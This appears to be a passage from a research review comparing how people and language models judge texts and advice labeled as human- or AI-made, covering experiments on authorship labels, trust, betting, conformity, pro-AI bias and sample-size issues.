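In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) ran a preregistered experiment, with the hypotheses and analysis plan published in advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, wrote two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, which was credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", to "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing", or to no one.

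The 254 people in the main analysis rated the story on creativity, originality, enjoyment and whether they would recommend it. On a combined scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was significant, on the combined scale or on any single question.

This result does not rule out an ordinary AI penalty. The 95% interval for the difference between the AI and human labels runs from about −0.64 to +0.24 points, and a 0.64-point penalty would be 11% of the scale. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized effects. But the unlabeled stories scored lowest, which does not support the idea that an AI label lowers the rating a story would get with no label.

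The labels did change how long readers thought the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes with the human label, 75 with no label and 6 with the AI label. The estimate without a label was about half the human one but about 12 times the AI one, which suggests that most readers assumed a human author. People who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more (r = 0.29). They may have valued the effort, or they may have assumed that a story they enjoyed had taken longer to write.

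The average may also combine opposite reactions. People whose view of AI was one standard deviation more favorable were more willing to recommend the story, by 1.17 points under the AI label and 0.39 points under the human label. Those who disliked AI preferred to recommend the human-labeled story, while those who liked it showed no such preference. The same labels could therefore have a different average effect in a sample with different attitudes toward AI.

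#### Machine-learning experts reading abstracts

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed machine learning abstracts to 69 people with a background in the field. Each abstract was the original, a version edited by Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, or one the model had written from the full paper. About half the participants were told which kind they were reading. The others had to guess, and were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), compared with 33% expected by chance.

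The table shows estimated ratings on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Abstract | Trust, source hidden | Trust, source disclosed | Clarity, source hidden | Clarity, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Human-written, AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Disclosure did not lower the ratings of any kind of abstract. Trust rose by about 0.4 points for human-written abstracts and 0.55 for edited ones, but hardly changed for abstracts written entirely by the model. When participants then saw all three versions and knew their sources, they strongly preferred the edited one.

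However, unlike participants in a normal blind condition, those in the "source hidden" group had to judge whether a language model had been involved, which may have made them suspicious of everything they read. If so, disclosure could have raised the ratings by ending that suspicion. The groups were also small, with about 35 people in each.

Akpinar and colleagues also report that readers' beliefs about authorship, right or wrong, were linked to their ratings. Either could have influenced the other. One participant complained that a human-written abstract gave no results and felt AI-generated. That reader seems to have noticed the fault first and then blamed an AI for it.

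### What predicts the direction?

**The type of task** matters in experiments on both advice and ratings of text, but its effect on ratings is less clear. If people distrust machines with subjective work, an AI label should lower ratings of stories more than ratings of essays. Li and colleagues had 407 online workers write short argumentative essays or stories, alone or with ChatGPT, and had 786 other people rate the results from one to five stars. Disclosing that ChatGPT had edited a text lowered ratings of stories but not of essays, as predicted. However, disclosing that ChatGPT had written the draft lowered ratings of both. It also changed which essays ranked in the top 10%, but hardly affected the ranking of stories.

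The clearest evidence on responses to advice is for the effect of **visible errors**, because Dietvorst and colleagues randomly chose who saw the algorithm's results. It is less clear how much visible errors affect responses to AI authors. Most readers today have seen a chatbot make mistakes, so they may judge an AI author as people judge an algorithm they have watched fail. A direct test would show participants a record of the AI's past successes and failures, which none of these authorship experiments did.

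Expertise in the task makes people less receptive to advice of any kind. Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same advice on four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. As before, the public gave the advice more weight when it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

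People's confidence in their own ability seems to affect how they judge texts as well. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who were confident in their own writing lowered their ratings of essays by 0.32 stars and of stories by 0.26 when they learned that ChatGPT had written the draft. Less confident people lowered their ratings of essays by 0.23 stars and did not significantly change their ratings of stories.

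Familiarity with AI does not always remove the penalty for using it. The penalty for a ChatGPT draft of an essay came mainly from people who knew little about ChatGPT, who lowered their ratings by 0.39 stars. But the penalty for stories edited by ChatGPT came mainly from people who knew it well. The essay result may help explain why the experts in the abstracts study, who had all used language models, did not penalize AI.

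**Whether the label suggests full automation** may matter most for texts. The results of several experiments seem to depend on who wrote the first draft. Li and colleagues found a larger and more consistent penalty when ChatGPT had written the draft than when it had edited a person's work. In the abstracts study, trust rose when readers learned that a person had written the original, even if a model had edited it afterwards. Satisfaction in Zhang and Gosline's experiment followed the same pattern, changing by +0.09 and +0.08 for texts that began with a human and by −0.05 and 0.00 for texts that began with an AI. Most of those changes were too small to be significant on their own, and willingness to pay did not follow the pattern as closely, so the pattern still needs to be tested.

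People's willingness to use advice also depends on whether they keep some control. In three studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Control over a text may have a different effect. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) asked researchers to edit abstracts written by people or by AI. When the researchers learned the source, they made fewer changes to the human abstracts, but their treatment of the AI abstracts barely changed. Since they could change any text as much as they liked, this difference seems to reflect deference to colleagues more than distrust of AI.

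## Do language models repeat human algorithm aversion and appreciation?

Language models have shown both algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation, but under different conditions than people do. People tend to accept an algorithm's advice until they see it make mistakes. In the most comparable test with language models, models from 2024 trusted human experts more than algorithms when they had seen no results from either, but favored algorithms after seeing both make mistakes. Models from 2025 showed much less of either tendency.

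### Trust without a track record

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) adapted two of the human experiments from the previous section to test language models. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.

The first study, based on a survey by Castelo and colleagues, covered 27 tasks, such as estimating air traffic, flying a plane and recommending music. For each task, the models rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a suitable specialist, such as a pilot or a journalist, and how much they would trust an algorithm. Each model did this 100 times per task, with no information about how well the specialist or the algorithm performed.

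All eight models gave the human higher trust scores than the algorithm on average. The gap ranged from 5.14 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 30.68 for Llama 3 70B. It averaged 21.16 points for the smaller models and 15.68 for the larger ones.

The models also tended to show the most distrust of algorithms on the tasks where people did. Bo and colleagues compared each model's gaps with those of the people in the original survey and found a significant positive relationship for every model, with steeper slopes for the larger ones. This is consistent with models learning such attitudes from human writing. However, the survey was published in 2019, so its results may also have been in the models' training data.

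The question compared a human specialist with an unspecified algorithm, which favored the human. When the researchers substituted an "expert algorithm", such as an autonomous driving algorithm for driving a car, the gap shrank but remained significant for every model. The gap grew when they wrote "LLM agent" instead.

### Bets after seeing ten predictions

The second study followed an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which participants became less willing to bet on a statistical model after seeing its results. It used six tasks, including predicting student performance, heart disease and whether an offender would commit another crime. In each trial, a language model received ten past cases with an algorithm's prediction, a specialist's prediction and the actual outcome. It then had to bet an imaginary $100 on either the algorithm or the specialist for the next case.

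In half of the trials, the algorithm was 90% accurate and the human 50%, and in the other half these figures were swapped. A model that always bet on the source with the better record would have bet on the algorithm half the time, but the models did so in 69.9% of trials on student performance and 69.6% on reoffending. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they bet on the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the cardiologist 34.6%, and made no clear choice in the rest.

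Bo and colleagues summarized the bets with a logistic regression:

log-odds of a correct bet = −0.78 + 2.04A + 1.52L + 0.58AL

A is 1 if the algorithm was the better predictor and 0 if the human was, and L is 1 for the larger model in a family and 0 for the smaller one. When the human was better, having been right nine times out of ten, the log-odds of a smaller model picking the human were −0.78. That is a probability of 31%, which is worse than chance. When the algorithm was better, the log-odds of a smaller model picking the algorithm were −0.78 + 2.04 = 1.26, or a probability of 78%.

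To check that the words "human" and "algorithm" were responsible, the researchers repeated two of the tasks with both sources described as algorithms. The models then showed no consistent preference for either source, except for one model in one task. This control doesn't rule out an effect from other wording in the prompts. The heart disease prompt began with "We've built an algorithm", which could have partly influenced the bets by suggesting that the user hoped the algorithm would win.

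### Does the contradiction survive in newer models?

On the six tasks that both studies used, a typical model favored the human 2.62 times as often in its ratings as in its bets. Six of the eight models leaned toward the human in one study and toward the algorithm in the other.

The models had more information when they bet than when they gave ratings, so their bets could reasonably differ from their ratings. Someone who generally trusts cardiologists more than algorithms can still sensibly bet on an algorithm with a better record. But the models often bet on the algorithm even when its record was worse, which was a mistake.

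In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both studies with six models from 2025: GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The original contradiction did not reappear. Five of the six models had no significant average trust gap, and GPT-5 had a slight one in favor of the algorithm.

All six nevertheless rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict. This can happen even when the average gap between the ratings is near zero. For example, if a model rated the algorithm 5 points higher on two tasks and the human 10 points higher on a third, its average gap would be zero, even though it preferred the algorithm on two of the three tasks. The newer models still preferred human experts for subjective tasks.

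The bets changed even more. The table converts both regressions into the probability of a correct bet on a typical task.

| Models | Human was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
| 2025, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2025, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The newer models still did slightly better when the algorithm was the right choice, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The test had also become too easy to reveal much, since a model that can count correct predictions will nearly always tell a record of 90% correct from one of 50%, so the label can have little effect. Comparing records of 70% and 60% would show more clearly whether a preference for algorithms remains.

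The mismatch is now smaller and reversed. All six models favor the human less often in ratings than in bets, and the difference is significant for four of them. Bo and colleagues suggest that the models have become better at reasoning and that newer training data may contain more favorable views of AI, but their experiments can't separate these causes.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, also gave a model information about past errors. Their GPT-4 agent combined two numerical predictions into one over many rounds, after seeing how far off each source had been in the previous round. They measured the weight on source i as

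weight on i = |prediction j − final| / (|prediction i − final| + |prediction j − final|)

so that a source gets more weight the closer the final prediction is to its own. In the test where both sources made large errors, the human label lowered the weight by 1.5 points out of 100 compared with an unidentified source. The machine-learning label had no significant effect. The agent's stated trust in the two sources did not differ significantly, so its trust scores were a poor guide to how it used the advice.

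In Feng and colleagues' estimates, an extra unit of past error reduced the weight the agent gave the human by 0.29 points and the algorithm by 0.30. These estimates do not support their conclusion that the agent penalized human errors more severely than algorithmic ones. The agent gave the human about 1.8 points less weight from the start, which is a small bias against human predictions but not a mirror image of how people react to seeing an algorithm err.

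### Advice from experts, friends and other models

The humans in the trust ratings were all specialists, so those ratings can't separate trust in humans from trust in expertise. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compared human experts, the user's friends and other LLMs as sources of advice. It tested Grok 3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 900 yes-or-no questions, split equally among reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment.

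In the first experiment, the models read prompts in which one, three, five or nine sources of the same kind gave the same answer. That answer was right half the time for every kind of source. The table shows how often the models agreed with a wrong answer from nine sources, in percent.

| Questions | Experts | Other LLMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5 | 16.0 | 20.5 |
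| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Moral judgment | 63.9 | 38.7 | 25.2 |

Friends had about as much influence as other LLMs, with differences of no more than 2 points. Some of the agreement would occur without influence, because a model that gets a yes-or-no question wrong on its own will also match the wrong advice. Without advice, the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong. Nine LLMs therefore misled them on few additional questions, compared with many for nine experts.

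In the second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj gave the model conflicting advice from one human and one LLM, then counted the answers that changed from those it gave without advice. When the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of the changes went toward the human, depending on the type of question. When the human was a friend, only 28% to 40% did, so most went toward the LLM. Few answers changed in either case, 7% to 13% with an expert and 4% to 10% with a friend.

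These results show the model deferring to expertise rather than to people. The experiment had no "expert LLM", so it's unclear whether an AI with the same credentials would have been as persuasive. A friend is also only one kind of human source, and there is no reason to expect the user's friends to know much about the question.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) used a plainer human label and found that AI sources had more influence. The experiment gave 12 open-weight models questions with a single correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, 17.4% when they were labeled "AI assistants" and 11.8% when they were labeled "human participants". Only the increase for AI assistants was statistically significant.

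The prompt described each model as an AI assistant, so the AI label also marked the other participants as members of the model's own group. Soffer and colleagues tested whether group membership alone could produce such an effect by assigning the models to a meaningless "Group Blue". The models then followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it came from Group Blue and 4.2% when it came from Group Green. A preference for AI sources may therefore have little to do with AI's perceived accuracy.

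People show the same tendency much more strongly than the models. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, people followed an obviously wrong majority 32% of the time when groups played no role, 58% when the majority came from their own group and 8% when it came from another group. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the effect. It halved their agreement with an unlabeled majority, to 6.7%, and most of the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

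Neither experiment found that an ordinary human source had an advantage over an AI one. But in the literary study, models favored passages labeled "Human-authored" over those labeled "AI-authored", though nothing suggested that the human was an expert. How a model reacts to AI as a writer evidently predicts poorly how it reacts to AI as a source of answers.

### Favoring AI as a subject

Models can also favor AI as a topic, career or investment, which is different from favoring AI authors. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They first asked the models for the five best options in investment, study, careers and startups, without mentioning AI.

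AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and its average position in those lists was 1.23. It was in nearly every list about study or startups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments. These figures don't establish a bias, since nobody knows how often AI should be recommended. The prompts were also about what was best or most promising "right now", which may make fashionable answers more likely.

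For a firmer test, the researchers used salaries from US applications for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. They matched AI jobs with other jobs in the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated salaries for the AI jobs by 11.0% on average and for the other jobs by 3.5%.

They then changed only the job title. An AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%, but the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid 2.7% more. The models therefore overstated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027 = 1.073). The titles could differ in more than the mention of AI, so part of the increase may come from other words.

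In a final test, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials particular college programs had awarded. Relative to the true numbers, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programs than for similar programs in other areas of computing (95% interval 13% to 46%). General optimism about technology would not explain this, because all the programs were in computing. For all 11 models, both the salary and the degree estimates were skewed toward AI.

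The job-title swap changes one phrase and keeps the rest fixed, as a source-label experiment does, but an AI job title describes work done by a person. A model could overestimate a machine-learning engineer's salary and also rate a poem lower for having an AI author. It could learn both tendencies from human writing, since people often describe AI as a growing industry and as a poor writer.

An experiment could separate a preference for AI as a subject from a reaction to AI as an author by having models rate articles about AI and about another subject, each under a human and an AI byline. A preference for the subject would raise the scores of articles about AI under both bylines, while a reaction to the author would make scores differ between bylines for both subjects.

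### People and models on the same tasks

The table compares people and models in four settings where both did the same or nearly the same task. In the first three rows, a positive number means that labeling the text as human-written led to more favorable judgments.

| Task | People | Models | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better literary imitation | +13.7 percentage points | +34.3 percentage points | Models, by 2.5 times |
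| Rating flawed arguments (1–5) | +0.82 | +0.14 | People, by about 6 times |
| Rating sound arguments (1–5) | −0.04 | +0.27 | Models |
| Trust in specialists and algorithms, 2024 models | Trusted the human more on 77% of tasks | Five of eight models did so on every task | Models |
| The same, 2025 models | As above | No significant average gap for five of six models, slightly toward the algorithm for GPT-5 | People |
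| Rating a news article that discloses AI help (1–7) | Less than 0.15 lower | 0.11 and 0.13 lower | About equal |

Neither people nor models are consistently more biased. Even within Nahar and colleagues' experiment on arguments, which group was more biased depended on whether the argument was flawed. Averaged over flawed and sound arguments, the label effect was 0.39 points for people and 0.20 for models.

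People were most lenient toward hasty generalizations and false dilemmas, while models were most lenient toward appeals to nature and tradition. Because of this difference, Nahar and colleagues suggest using models to check human judgments. That could reduce the human bonus for flawed arguments, but it would have made matters worse in the literary experiment, where the models reacted more strongly than people did.

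People and models differ least in the news row, which comes from the experiment by Cheong and colleagues. That experiment used only one article and two small models, too few to show that people and models generally treat news alike.

The trust comparison is the least direct, since Castelo and colleagues published their survey in 2019, the newer models date from 2025, and people's attitudes may have changed in between. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking with a chatbot, talking with another person, or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic.

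The chatbots shared more facts and gave reasons more often, so the ratings may reflect better advice rather than trust in AI. Donations did not differ between the groups, including the one that received no advice. People's ratings can therefore be a poor guide to their decisions, as the 2024 models' ratings were to their bets.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Algorithm aversion, in its original sense, is a reaction to seeing an algorithm make errors. A language model that rates a story labeled "AI-generated" has usually seen no earlier work by that author, so a low score is closer to the general distrust that people report in surveys. In the two experiments that showed models a record of errors, one by Bo and colleagues and one by Feng and colleagues, the models tended to favor the algorithm.

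"Algorithm" and "LLM" also mean different things. An "algorithm" in the older experiments was usually a statistical formula for making predictions, while an "LLM" is a text generator with a reputation for inventing facts. The 2024 models trusted an "LLM agent" less than an "algorithm" on the same tasks, so researchers can't assume that an effect found with one name will hold for the other. When the label appears on a story, what matters is writing ability, and neither name is much evidence of that.

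A language model that repeats human bias could favor either humans or AI, because it is itself an AI. People who distrust algorithms may be repeating a common opinion about machines, or favoring their own kind. A model that had learned the opinion would favor humans, as most models did in the literary experiment, while one that had learned to favor its own kind would favor AI, as the models tested by Soffer and colleagues did.

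#### A thousand answers from one model

Finally, 500 answers from one model show only how that model responds, so they are not equivalent to a sample of 500 people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which proposes standards for psychological research with language models, warns that treating repeated answers as separate participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

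A standard formula shows how much this matters. If k models each answer m times, and any two answers from the same model have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent answers is

n = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose eight models each answer 100 times and ρ is 0.5. The 800 answers carry as much information as 800 / 50.5, or about 16, independent ones. Increasing the runs to 1,000 per model still gives about 16, because more answers from the same models add almost no information about models in general. Adding eight new models would double that number if they were independent of the first eight.

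Different models' answers are probably not independent, since models learn from overlapping data and often from one another's output. For this reason, Trabelsi and colleagues do not count agreement among their 11 models as 11 separate confirmations. Repeated answers from one model are still useful to someone who plans to use that model and wants to know how it responds to a particular prompt.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that models' answers also tend to vary less than people's. This can distort comparisons that divide an effect by the spread of the answers, as many psychological studies do. If a label lowers people's and a model's ratings by the same 0.12 points, but the standard deviation is 1.2 for people's ratings and 0.3 for the model's, the standardized effect is 0.1 for people and 0.4 for the model. The model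 would then seem four times as biased as people.
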